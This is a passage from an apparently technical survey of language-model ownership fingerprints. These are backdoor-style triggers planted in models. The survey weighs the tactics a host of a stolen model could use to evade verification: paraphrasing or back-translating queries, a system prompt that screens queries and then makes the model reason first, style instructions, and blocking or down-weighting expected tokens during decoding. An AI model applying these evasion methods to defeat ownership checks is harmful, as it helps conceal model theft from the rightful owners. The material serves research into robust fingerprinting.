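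Triggers that depend on meaning lost less. The CTCC fingerprint, which responds to a contradiction between two messages, kept about 90% at the lower setting and 80% at the higher one. KinGuard trains the model on more than 300 short narratives about two invented families. The verifier sends the first half of a narrative and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half. Xu, Tian and colleagues report 100% at both settings, but this figure is an AUC, on which even an unfingerprinted Llama-2 scored 55%. The 100% score means that the narratives remained easy to tell from other texts, and it isn't comparable with the share of queries that draw a secret answer.

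Deleting characters is better seen as a stress test than as something a host would do to paying customers. If a host deletes 5% of characters, a five-letter word has about a 77% chance of staying whole, and at 10% the chance is 59%. Language models can handle many typing errors, but a missing digit or bracket can change the task. None of these papers measured how much deletion lowers the quality of ordinary answers.

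### EverTracer's probability test

EverTracer fingerprints a model with 100 ordinary texts, such as news items, instead of a secret answer. The owner trains the model on these texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. A model gives unusually high probability to a text it has memorised, and changing a few words lowers that probability more than it would for a text the model was not trained on.

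To measure the fall, the verifier makes altered copies of each text *x* in pairs. A small model, T5-Base, replaces some of the words, moving the meaning one way in the copy $x_k^+$ and the opposite way in $x_k^-$. "Babies" might become "children" in one copy and "adults" in the other. With *K* pairs, the fall under a model θ is

$$d_\theta(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p_\theta(x_k^+)+\log p_\theta(x_k^-)\right]$$

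(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its decision rule treats a high score as a sign of memory, which requires this order.)

Changing some texts sharply lowers their log-probability under any model, perhaps because the changes break up a stock phrase. The owner therefore trains a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source and subtracts the drop under that model from the drop under the suspect model. If the log-probability drops by 30 under the suspect model and by 13 under the reference model, the score is 17. For a text that the suspect model had never seen, the drops might be 14 and 13, giving a score of 1. The verifier sets the threshold so that at most 5% of unseen texts pass, and the FSR is the share of the 100 fingerprint texts that pass.

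With 10% of characters deleted, the AUC on Llama-2 was 0.47, no better than guessing, yet 37% of the fingerprint texts (the FSR) still passed a threshold meant to admit 5%. This can happen if some fingerprint texts kept very high scores while many others scored below the unseen texts. On Llama-3 the AUC stayed at 0.99 or above. Xu, Han and Xing suggest that the stronger model still links a damaged text to the one it memorised, whereas the damage breaks that link in Llama-2. They did not test this explanation.

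EverTracer does not test a host that paraphrases queries, which looks like a serious threat. The method compares the model's response to an original query with its responses to reworded copies. If the host rewords every query, the model never sees the original, and the difference that the verifier is looking for should shrink or vanish.

However, the host could avoid the test more easily by no longer offering token probabilities. The test needs the probability of every token in the text that the verifier sends, so it can't be run on an API that returns only words, or one that returns probabilities only for the words the model writes. Xu, Han and Xing call the access it needs "gray-box" and note that many commercial and research services offer token probabilities. Customers who only want text would not notice if a host stopped offering them.

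### Paraphrase and back-translation

Prompt rephrasing, which Nasery and colleagues listed in 2025 among the risks that "remain under-explored for model fingerprinting", is now better studied. The benchmark LeaFBench has a query-rewriting condition, ZeroPrint's evaluation includes a paraphrase test, and *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests six schemes against both paraphrase and back-translation on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

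The six schemes include Scalable Fingerprinting, also called Perinucleus, and PROSE, Sun and colleagues' own scheme. Scalable Fingerprinting is a backdoor scheme that pairs ordinary instructions with sensible but unlikely answers, and this test used 1,024 pairs. PROSE trains the model to end its answers to mathematics problems with a sentence that follows one of a few private patterns. The patterns fix how the parts of the sentence relate but not the wording. The verifier sends 100 new problems and counts the conclusions that fit a pattern.

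The host's rewriter was a DeepSeek model. For back-translation it went from English to French and back. The ranges cover the three models.

| Scheme | Matches, query intact | Paraphrased | Back-translated | Ownership verified after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 6 tests |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 67–100% | 11–25% | 23–41% | 1 of 6 |
| Chain&Hash | 70–90% | 40–50% | 40–60% | 6 of 6 |
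| CTCC | 100% | 98–99% | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| PROSE | 96–100% | 93–97% | 97–100% | 6 of 6 |
| Watermark on mathematics answers | statistical test | statistical test | statistical test | 6 of 6 |

Instructional Fingerprinting was the most robust of the older schemes to character deletion, but it failed completely when queries were paraphrased. Deleting a tenth of its garbled string leaves most of it in place, whereas a language model rewriting the query in natural English can drop all of it. Random deletion hurt CTCC more than paraphrasing did, because CTCC relies on a contradiction that a good paraphrase preserves but missing letters can obscure. A scheme's performance in a deletion test is therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand paraphrasing by a host.

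Scalable Fingerprinting uses natural instructions, but rewording them still removed most of the matches, so the models must have largely memorised the wording. Verification failed partly because the rule is strict. It allows for an unrelated model that matches a third of the time, so it requires about 401 matches out of 1,024. After paraphrasing, the three fingerprinted models still gave between 110 and 255 matches, while the three models without fingerprints gave none. A verifier who had tested enough unrelated models to justify a lower threshold could probably have identified all three fingerprinted models.

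Chain&Hash has a looser rule that requires only two matches among ten questions. Since each expected answer is one of 256, an unrelated model that guessed among them would reach two matches less than once in a thousand tests. Halving the number of matches doesn't help a host avoid identification. Even the 28% match rate that Chain&Hash kept on Llama-3 after heavy deletion would identify the model in about four tests out of five, if the ten questions succeed or fail independently.

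The watermark's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. On Llama-3.2-3B, it barely passed with unmodified queries, with a p-value of 0.0005 against a limit of 0.001, and it failed when Sun and colleagues switched to greedy decoding. Its p-values were lower after rewriting, which suggests that chance variation was larger than any effect of the rewriting. The watermark was much stronger on the two Qwen models.

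Sun and colleagues did not test an adversarial-example fingerprint, though one seems unlikely to survive rewriting. They gave the rewriter a general instruction to paraphrase, but a host that knew about CTCC could ask it to remove contradictions. Their rewriter was also almost certainly far more capable than the models that received the rewritten queries, and a host that needed to steal one of those models probably wouldn't have such a rewriter. It could use a small paraphraser instead, since rewording a question is easier than answering it, but a small one would make more mistakes, and the test didn't measure how many.

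### What rewriting costs the host

Neither Xu, Han and Xing nor Sun and colleagues measured how much rewriting queries delays a model's answers or reduces their accuracy, so these effects can only be inferred. Sun and colleagues ran six sets of benchmark questions, but only to test whether planting a fingerprint harms a model.

The model can't start answering until the rewriter has finished, so the user waits for the whole rewrite before seeing the first word. A rewriter that produces 100 tokens a second needs two seconds for a 200-token question and more than three minutes for a 20,000-token contract. Back-translation doubles both times. To reduce the delay, the host could rewrite only the user's instruction and leave long documents alone, or rewrite only queries that a perplexity filter flags as slightly unusual. The verifier can get around the first shortcut by hiding a trigger in a document,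 and the second by writing a more natural query.

Loss of meaning is worse for some users than for others. Somebody who asks for proofreading will get nothing useful if the rewriter has already corrected the errors. A lawyer who asks about the exact wording of a clause needs that wording kept. Renaming a function can break a program, and a changed digit spoils a calculation, which is why Sun and colleagues told their rewriter to keep all numbers. A verifier can also detect rewriting by asking the model to repeat a sentence exactly and checking whether it comes back changed.

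A careful host would tell its rewriter to leave code, names, numbers and quotations unchanged, so an exact trigger placed in any of these would survive. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows a trigger surviving in the related setting of malicious backdoors, where the defender does the rewriting. A 72-billion-parameter model rephrased the request but kept the emoji that served as the trigger, and the backdoor worked as before.

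*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports how often backdoors fired in models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Without a defence, they fired in about 89% of attempts on average. Paraphrasing the request lowered this to 24% on one set of problems. GPT-5, which did the paraphrasing, could leave trigger words in place, and when it replaced them with similar words, the result depended on the model that received them. After paraphrasing, one type of backdoor still fired in 61% of attempts on Qwen2.5-Coder and in 14% on CodeLlama. A host's rewriter may therefore work well on one stolen model and poorly on another.

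### Triggers built to withstand rewriting

The obvious defence is to train the model on altered versions of the trigger. Chain&Hash already does something similar by surrounding its questions with random tokens during training. In Sun and colleagues' version, each question appeared in 192 training examples, with padding, repetition and added instructions. None of those examples was a paraphrase, but the variety may have helped the model respond to the question itself rather than to one exact input. This could partly explain why Chain&Hash kept about half its matches where Scalable Fingerprinting lost most of them.

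Training on paraphrases has given uneven results. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) studied models that handle both text and images, with backdoors that make them hide a message in their output when a certain phrase appears. Each phrase had eleven wordings, six for training and five held back for testing. For ten phrases on one model, OmniGen2, the paper compared training with the exact wording alone to training with paraphrases. At a 5% false-alarm rate, paraphrase training raised the detection rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but one phrase's 65-point gain accounts for all of that. The other nine fell slightly on average, and one of them lost 28 points. These backdoors were not fingerprints for language models, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a reason to test each trigger separately before relying on paraphrase training. The verifier can also vary the questions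 without changing the model, as EditMF allows by accepting several phrasings.

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), short for dual-layer nested fingerprinting, defines the trigger by a rule instead of a fixed text. The model gives the fingerprint answer only if the query has both an outer layer of style and an inner layer of content. In one version, the query contains code with a specially named variable. In the other, it is in Shakespearean prose and uses certain chosen words.

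To teach the model this, Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained it on four kinds of query: those with both layers, only the style, only the inner cue, and neither. Only the first kind leads to the fingerprint answer. In a test that mixed familiar triggers with new ones built on the same pattern, the FSR was 100% on all three models they tried. Only three of 10,000 everyday prompts set off the fingerprint. As with CTCC, the verifier can replace leaked triggers with new ones made by the same rule.

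Xu, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the nested fingerprint survives paraphrasing or deletion. Nesting ought to make it more fragile, because a rewriter needs to destroy only one layer. If each of the two layers had an independent 80% chance of surviving, both would survive 64% of the time. The Shakespearean version looks especially weak, because a rewriter that aims for plain English will modernise the prose.

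The code version should resist paraphrasing better, because its trigger sits in text that a paraphraser can't safely change. A host that knew about DNF could still parse the code, give every variable a neutral name and restore the original names in the answer. That would remove the trigger without breaking the program, but the model would also lose the hints that well-chosen names give about the code's purpose.

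## Changing the surrounding prompt: system instructions, reasoning and retrieved text

A host that passes on the verifier's query word for word can still change the answer, because the model never receives the query alone. It receives one long text that also contains the system prompt, any earlier messages and any documents the host has looked up. Let *q* be the query and *c* everything around it. The probability of a fingerprint answer *y* of *L* tokens is

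$$P(y\mid c,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(y_i\mid c,q,y_{<i})$$

Every factor depends on *c*. The owner made the fingerprint with particular surrounding text, often none, and the host can choose different text.

A new prompt is less likely to suppress a fingerprint when the model strongly favours the fingerprint answer. Suppose one fingerprint's first token has a probability of 99.9% and another's has 60%. With greedy decoding, both appear every time, giving each fingerprint an FSR of 100%. Now suppose the host's prompt divides the odds of each token by seven. The first probability drops only to 99.3%, but the second drops to 18%, and another word will probably replace the fingerprint. An FSR measured without the host's prompt doesn't capture this difference in robustness.

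### Instructions about style

The added text doesn't need to mention fingerprints. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) tried seven system prompts. One was an ordinary assistant instruction, and one asked for courtesy. Two imposed a persona (a pirate and a snarky assistant), two fixed the opening words of every answer, and one told the model to refuse any question that wasn't about the weather. They measured fingerprint strength, which is the probability that the model gives the expected answer, rather than the FSR.

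Instructional Fingerprinting, planted in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was strong without a system prompt and with the ordinary one. Its strength fell below 4% when the prompt asked for courtesy and below 0.01% with the other five prompts. Scalable Fingerprinting's FSR fell from 100% to below 10% under style instructions. Training the fingerprint inside the model's chat template raised that FSR to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably on ordinary questions.

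These prompts differ greatly in how much they degrade the host's service. Few services could make every answer sound like a pirate, and a chatbot that discussed only the weather would lose most of its customers. A request for courtesy barely affects the service, yet it was enough to disable Instructional Fingerprinting. Making every answer open with the same words defeats only prefix matching if the fingerprint answer follows immediately.

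### Reviewing the query, then reasoning

*ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system prompt designed to suppress fingerprints, called the Generation Revision Intervention (GRI) attack. It is named after an existing technique in which a model checks and corrects an answer it has already written. In GRI, the model does the check before it answers, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model checks the query for signs of a fingerprint test, such as certain keywords or odd patterns. If it finds any, it gives a harmless stock reply. Otherwise, it moves to the second stage, where it is prompted to reason step by step towards an accurate, relevant answer.

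The second stage works by putting text between the query and the answer. If *z* is the reasoning that the model writes first, the probability of the fingerprint answer becomes

$$P(y\mid c,q)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid c,q)\,P(y\mid c,q,z)$$

The model learned in training to give the fingerprint answer directly after the query. If it first writes a paragraph of reasoning about bougainvillea thorns, it is much more likely to follow with a sensible remark about thorns than with an unrelated secret word. A fingerprint can survive if training makes the model so likely to answer at once that it skips the reasoning.

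In Wu and colleagues' published examples, the review catches an Instructional Fingerprinting query by its telltale wording. A Chain&Hash question passes the review, but the reasoning instruction leads to a normal answer.

The host doesn't need to train anything or run a second model, and Wu and colleagues describe the extra delay as negligible. But they didn't measure how GRI affects ordinary users. Their utility tests compare models before and after planting a fingerprint, without the GRI prompt. Step-by-step reasoning usually makes answers longer, which uses more compute and makes users wait longer, unless the service already makes its model reason first. The review could also lead the model to refuse a customer who pastes in garbled text or asks how fingerprinting works.

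### Training method matters more than the prose suggests

Wu and colleagues tested GRI on 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted ten fingerprints per model using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The averages below come from their results for individual models.

| Scheme | Training | Average FSR before GRI | Average FSR under GRI | Range under GRI |
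|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | LoRA | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain&Hash | LoRA | 57% | 25% | 0–100% |
| Chain&Hash | Full | 99% | 99% | 80–100% |
| ImF | LoRA | 91% | 76% | 20–100% |
| ImF | Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text says that GRI drives both older schemes "to near-zero or completely to 0%" under LoRA. That is true of Instructional Fingerprinting on every model. Chain&Hash varied widely, and it kept all ten fingerprints on Mistral-7B. On Qwen-2.5-7B its FSR was already 0% before the attack, so that model had never learned the fingerprints. (Two tables in the paper also disagree about ImF under LoRA. The FSRs of 20% and 100% for two small Llama models are swapped, which leaves the average unchanged.)

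Even the weak LoRA version of Chain&Hash often remained identifiable under GRI. Its rule requires two matches, which 12 of the 15 models produced before GRI and 8 still produced under it.

The most informative comparison is between models with the same FSR before the attack. On Llama-3.2-3B, Chain&Hash scored 100% with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Under GRI, the LoRA version fell to 40%, while the fully fine-tuned version stayed at 100%. The same happened on Gemma-2-2B, where the LoRA version fell to 20%. The arithmetic about odds would predict this if full fine-tuning gave the fingerprint answer a larger lead over other answers.

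A further experiment supports this, although it also changes the weights. Wu and colleagues took the fully fine-tuned Chain&Hash models and trained them further on everyday instructions. This alone lowered the average FSR to 75%, and adding GRI lowered it to 55%. On Llama-3.2-1B, neither the extra training nor GRI removed any fingerprints when used alone, but together they removed eight of the ten. The extra training had apparently weakened the fingerprints enough for the GRI prompt to remove most of them.

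*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also tested GRI, on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with full fine-tuning. The ASR was 100% against Instructional Fingerprinting and 0% against Chain&Hash and ImF. These results agree with the earlier tables, but they aren't an independent replication because the two teams overlap heavily.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to keywords that the review can detect, which appear in Instructional Fingerprinting queries but not in those of the other two schemes. Keywords can't be the whole explanation, because Chain&Hash queries also lack them under LoRA, and GRI still removed more than half of the working fingerprints there. The reasoning instruction evidently also helps remove fingerprints when they are weak.

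The keyword explanation may be unnecessary for Instructional Fingerprinting. Russinovich and colleagues almost eliminated that fingerprint on one model by asking for courtesy, without any review. The model learns the fingerprint inside a fixed dialogue, so perhaps any unfamiliar system prompt disrupts it. Testing this would require running the two GRI stages separately and comparing each with a harmless prompt of similar length, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues did.

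LoRA probably did not cause the weak fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues also used LoRA to plant Chain&Hash fingerprints, which still worked under all seven system prompts they tested. They kept training until the model gave every fingerprint answer with a probability of at least 90%. Wu and colleagues mixed ten fingerprint pairs with fifty ordinary ones for each scheme, and describe no such stopping rule. An owner can therefore use LoRA if they check the probability of each answer, not only whether it appears.

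### Making the answer fit the question

Reasoning can easily displace Chain&Hash answers because the answers are unrelated to the questions. ImF, short for implicit fingerprint, removes this mismatch by having the model owner write the answer first and then find a question that it fits.

The answer carries a hidden message identifying the owner. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography. The owner converts the message to bits and has a language model write a text one token at a time. At each step, the method sorts the possible next tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability, and the next bits of the message select a group. With four groups, for example, two bits select one. The model then draws a token from that group in the usual way.

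If the message's bits look random, each group comes up about as often as it would in ordinary sampling, so the text reads naturally. When a single token has more than half the probability, the groups can't be balanced, and the method hides no bits at that step.

Next, a language model drafts a question, set out as a series of steps, that suits the answer's topic and style. The owner puts this question to the target model. If the target model already gives an answer close to the intended one, a match would prove nothing, so the language model revises the question and the owner tries again. (The printed algorithm reverses this test and stops when the two answers are similar, but the text describes the process clearly.) A person checks the final pair, and the owner trains the target model on it.

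In the paper's example, the question is a request for a very short summary of what scientific journals discussed in 2014 and 2015, with a list of points to cover. The fingerprint answer is a summary of the requested length, so reasoning towards a relevant answer moves the model towards the fingerprint, or at least not far from it. But many other summaries would fit equally well, and the verifier needs the model to give this one.

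To test whether the step-by-step questions help, Wu and colleagues also built ImF fingerprints without them. Under LoRA, these had an average FSR of 61% before GRI and 32% under it, compared with 91% and 76% for the complete method. The paper's text says leaving out the steps cut the FSR on Llama-3.1-8B under GRI from 70% to 20% or less, but its table gives 70% for that model with or without the steps, and 20% for the instruction-tuned version.

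With full fine-tuning, the fingerprints without steps averaged 82% both before and under GRI. The steps helped the model learn the fingerprints, but GRI removed almost none of the learned fingerprints, whether or not they included steps. Full fine-tuning also protected Chain&Hash, whose answers don't fit their questions at all. So a close fit between question and answer seems to matter mainly when the training is weak.

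The hidden message could help to prove whose fingerprint it is, but no test isolates the effect of the steganography, so there is no evidence that it makes the fingerprint harder to suppress. The questions may also be easy to recognise. A host that knew about ImF could look for requests for a summary in numbered steps and treat them differently, although ordinary users might well make such requests too. Both ImF and Chain&Hash remain vulnerable to attacks on decoding and to hosts that combine several models.

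### Training the fingerprint to override the prompt

Chain&Hash leaves the mismatch in place and instead teaches the model to give the fingerprint answer whatever surrounds the question. GPT-4 writes a varied set of system prompts, and the owner trains each question under many of them with the same answer every time. The training examples also put two to five random tokens before and after the question. In effect, the training maximises the answer's average log-probability over system prompts *c* and paddings $s_1$ and $s_2$:

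$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s_1,s_2}\left[\log P(r\mid c,\,s_1\,q\,s_2)\right]$$

where *r* is the fingerprint answer. For a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, the owner varies the chat template instead. Other examples preserve normal behaviour. They include ordinary questions on the same subjects as the fingerprints, and a penalty keeps the model's answers to them close to those of the original.

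Without the varied prompts, the pirate and weather prompts defeated the fingerprint on all three models that Russinovich and colleagues tested. With them, fingerprint strength stayed above 99% under all seven prompts for questions made of ten random tokens, and averaged 82.8% for questions in natural language.

Russinovich and colleagues also calculated how many trials a verifier needs for a 99% chance of getting two different correct answers. Random questions always needed one trial. For natural questions, 15 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt needed one trial and five needed between two and five. The remaining combination, the pirate prompt on Phi-3-mini, needed 21 trials. Even that is a small number of queries, so none of the seven prompts would let a host evade a verifier willing to run enough trials.

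The owner therefore has to choose between random questions, which hold up best when the prompt changes but which a perplexity filter would catch, and natural questions, which pass the filter but are more sensitive to the prompt. A host could use a filter against the random questions and a style instruction against the natural ones, but Russinovich and colleagues didn't test that combination. None of their seven prompts includes an instruction to reason first, so the best evidence on the effect of reasoning is the GRI results for full fine-tuning.

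If the host tells its model to discuss only the weather, a fingerprint answer that overrides this instruction stands out. A host could watch for such answers, though models also disobey instructions for other reasons. Some fingerprint answers may also appear in reply to ordinary questions when the prompt is unusual. Russinovich and colleagues put this at less than 1% of cases and note that the leaked phrases look like normal output.

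The hashing in the scheme's name serves a different purpose: it stops owners from inventing fingerprints after the event. Someone could ask a rival's model ten questions, write down the replies and present them as secret fingerprints. Chain&Hash prevents the claimant from choosing the answers freely. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The owner prepares a set *Q* of ten questions and a list *R* of 256 possible answers, and gives question $q_i$ the answer numbered

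$$j_i=\mathrm{Hash}(q_i\,\|\,Q\,\|\,R)\bmod 256$$

where ‖ means joining texts together. Because the whole set goes into every hash, changing one question reassigns all ten answers.

Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten answers at no more than one in 256¹⁰. But their rule accepts two matches, which a dishonest claimant could reach much more easily. Each small change to the question set reassigns the answers at random. If a model's real replies to ten questions all begin with phrases on the list, about one change in 1,500 would produce two matches, and a computer can try that many in well under a second. Requiring more matches would help, as would making owners register their questions before the disputed model appears. Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims in favour of whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version, which helps only when the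 true owner can show one.

### Fingerprints that the owner did not plant

These results concern backdoors. For fingerprints found in an unmodified model, the broadest test is LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. It compares 13 source models with 149 model instances, making 1,937 pairs, and the task is to decide whether the instance in each pair derives from the source. Newer papers, including *SetPrint* (2026), still use it.

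Many of the 149 instances have altered weights. Others are instruction-tuned models with unchanged weights, run with a general-purpose system prompt, a role to play, an instruction to reason, changed sampling settings, or retrieved documents. In retrieval, the host looks up passages related to a query and places them in the prompt. A final group combines two simple manipulations by a hostile host.

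Four of the methods tested need only queries and answers. LLMmap uses a trained network to compare answers to a set of probing questions. Model Equality Testing uses a statistical test to check whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting, a simple baseline, averages numerical summaries of the answers' meaning. TRAP uses optimised strings. The figures are AUCs.

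| Condition | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | Sentence embeddings | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction-tuned models | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| General-purpose prompt | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.585 | 0.728 |
| Role play | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.631 | 0.762 |
| Reasoning prompt | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| Sampling settings | 0.679 | 0.728 | 0.618 | 0.757 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.568 | 0.697 |
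| Hostile manipulation | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.603 | 0.767 |

Most of the changes are small. Retrieved documents lowered TRAP's AUC the most, by 0.06, perhaps because its string was not optimised for prompts containing a long, unfamiliar passage. Only seven instances used retrieval, so this is weak evidence. General-purpose prompts weakened all four methods more than role play did, which is surprising, since a role should change the style of the answers more.

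TRAP's AUC was 0.757 for plain models and 0.767 under hostile manipulation, but this difference could easily be chance and is not good evidence that TRAP resists a hostile host. Over the whole benchmark, its AUC was 0.712, with a standard deviation of 0.027 between repeated trials. When Shao and colleagues counted only false-alarm rates up to 5%, TRAP's score fell slightly under manipulation, from 0.701 to 0.696.

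TRAP also performed poorly before any manipulation. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, it recognised only 23% of the related ones across the benchmark. A host would usually escape detection without doing anything, so the manipulation had little room to lower the detection rate. Shao and colleagues also limited TRAP's search to 100 rounds to save time. They considered this enough, but a longer search might have produced stronger fingerprints and so a more demanding test.

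In one of the two manipulations, a small language model rewrites the query. In the other, the host adds random noise to the scores from which the model computes token probabilities. Shao and colleagues describe them separately but pool the results of all 14 instances, so the effect of each manipulation is unknown.

If half of the instances used rewriting, and rewriting had reduced TRAP to guessing while noise had no effect, the pooled AUC would be about 0.63. The reported AUC is far higher, at 0.767, so much of the optimised string probably survived. The rewriter had only half a billion parameters and may have copied text it couldn't parse. Instructional Fingerprinting collapsed under a DeepSeek rewriter, so a capable paraphraser would be a much harder test.

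LeaFBench leaves out planted fingerprints, but Sun and colleagues tested how sampling settings affect them. They tried three temperatures (which control how randomly the model picks words), greedy decoding, and sampling from only the ten most probable tokens. They could still verify all five of their non-watermark schemes on all three models under every setting. The watermark on mathematics answers failed on Llama-3.2-3B at the lowest temperature and under greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling settings are unlikely to hide a well-learned backdoor, because its answer is already by far the most probable one.

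### Asking for a choice instead of a text

The four methods in LeaFBench mostly compare the wording of answers, which is what a system prompt changes most easily. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. A model told to act as a pirate may phrase an answer differently than when told to be a polite assistant, but still choose the same option.

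Their method, also called Stemma, searches 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and keeps 40 for each source model. On each of these, the source model must choose the same wrong option when the options are reordered and prefer it by a wide margin, and an unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. The shared errors in the Llama3-V affair were convincing for the same reason. In one illustration, a relative of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with it on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

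Zhang and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models in 11 set-ups each, covering system prompts, role play, reasoning, retrieval and decoding. Stemma's AUC was 0.995, while four earlier methods, including LLMmap, scored between 0.55 and 0.69. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma recognised 93.5% of related models, while the best of the earlier methods recognised 22.6%. A weak result on LeaFBench therefore doesn't mean that changing the prompt hides a model from every black-box test.

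This test assumes that the host changes its prompt for ordinary reasons and does not try to detect fingerprint queries or alter the answers to them. Because the questions and their correct answers are public, a hostile host could easily recognise an MMLU question and return the right option, which would destroy the match and even improve the service's benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing the questions from several collections or writing private ones. The host could not look up the answers to private questions, but it could still recognise the multiple-choice format and send those queries to another model.

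## Suppressing fingerprint words during decoding

A host that leaves the query and the prompt alone still decides how the model's output becomes words. At each step, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The host sets the temperature *T*. A value of 1 keeps the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher value makes them more even. The host can also exclude tokens before it picks the next one.

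Most queries have many acceptable answers, so an answer can usually begin in several ways, but a backdoor fingerprint has one dominant beginning because the training rewards a single answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained their models until the loss, $-\log p$, fell below 0.005, which for a one-token answer means a probability above 99.5%. Before training, the answers had an average probability of 1.4%.

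Such an answer is easy to remove. If the host blocks a set of tokens *B*, the others share the missing probability in proportion to what they had:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{1-\sum_{b\in B}p_b}$$

Suppose the model gives the secret word a probability of 99% and "The" 0.6%. Once the host blocks the secret word, the probability of "The" rises to 60%. The 1% originally spread over the other words may still reflect what the model would have output before the owner planted the fingerprint, in which case the new answer will be sensible.

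### Raising the temperature

A crude way to suppress a memorised answer is to raise the temperature *T*, which takes the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*. If the odds of a secret word over its only alternative are 99 to 1, a temperature of 2 reduces them to about 10 to 1, so the model still picks the word 91% of the time. Ordinary tasks suffer much more because they need many correct tokens in a row. If a solution to a mathematics problem takes 50 tokens, each with the same initial odds of 99 to 1, the chance of getting them all right falls from 61% to under 1%.

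Real models tolerate changed words better than this, since a different word is not always a wrong one, but experiments support the same conclusion. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues raised the temperature of a model with 1,024 fingerprints, its accuracy on school mathematics fell faster than the share of fingerprints they could detect. They also compared six fingerprinted models with 14 unrelated ones under several sampling methods, and ten queries were enough to separate the two groups well.

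Teaching the model two secret answers to each question improved detection at high temperatures, because either of the two most likely tokens then counted as a match. This would not help much against a host that deletes the most likely tokens, because the host could delete more of them.

More recently, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) found the same weakness in a milder form. Its fingerprints on Qwen3-1.7B kept an AUC above 0.91 at every temperature tested. High temperature weakened the fingerprints most, and sampling from only the most probable tokens barely weakened them.

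### Three attacks on one question

Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed three attacks that target the fingerprint answer instead of randomising everything. Suppose the fingerprint answer to their toy query about the capital of France is "Paris".

In SuppressTop-k, the host deletes the *k* most probable tokens at each of the first few steps and picks from the rest. If the most likely first tokens are "Paris", "paris" and "The", deleting the top two leaves "The". A verifier who compares answers token by token will never find a match, because the host always deletes the expected token.

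Comparing text instead of tokens makes the verifier harder to fool. If a host deletes the top three tokens, the model may output the fragment "Par" and then complete it to "Paris". The model may also give the answer later, as in "The capital of France is Paris", which fails prefix matching but passes keyword matching.

SuppressNeighbor is designed to block fragments of the secret word as well as the whole word. The host treats the most probable opening tokens as candidates for the secret word. For several steps, it blocks them and any token that begins with one of them or forms the beginning of one, ignoring case. Blocking "Paris" therefore also blocks "Par" and "paris". Decoding then returns to normal so that a longer answer can recover.

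An owner can get around this by training the model to answer in a whole sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and checking only for the keyword "Paris". The most likely first word is then "The", and blocking it doesn't stop the model from producing "Paris" a few words later.

SuppressLookahead finds the keyword by writing several short drafts, each starting with a different likely token. The host records the probable tokens at every step, ignores common function words and words from the query, and looks for those that keep recurring with high probability, as "Paris" does in every draft. The host then lowers the probability of the recurring words for the next several steps. It does not ban them completely, because some may be unrelated to the fingerprint.

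The answers in this table are illustrations, and the keyword is "Paris" throughout.

| Expected answer | Attack | Tokens blocked | Answer returned | Prefix | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | SuppressTop-k | "Paris", "paris" | The capital of France is Paris. | no | match |
| Paris | SuppressTop-k | "Paris", "paris", "The" | Paris. (from "Par" and "is") | match | match |
| Paris | SuppressNeighbor | "Paris" and similar spellings | It is the city on the Seine. | no | no |
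| The capital of France is Paris | SuppressNeighbor | "The" and similar spellings | Capital of France is Paris. | no | match |
| The capital of France is Paris | SuppressLookahead | "Paris" | The capital of France lies on the Seine. | no | no |

Under keyword matching, Instructional Fingerprinting had an FSR of 100% without an attack. SuppressTop-k lowered it to 62%, and SuppressLookahead lowered it to 12.5%. At 12.5%, a model with 16 fingerprints would still give two secret answers, which could be enough to identify it if an unrelated model would almost never produce them.

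A looser matching rule forces the host to suppress more words for longer, which reduces utility. With the toy query, the host suppresses the same words for a customer who really wants to know the capital of France as it does for the verifier.

SuppressTop-k and SuppressNeighbor need almost no extra computation, because the host only edits a list that the model has already produced. SuppressLookahead needs more, and the host has to write the drafts before it can send the user the first word, although it can write them all at the same time.

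### Suppressing only when the model is too certain

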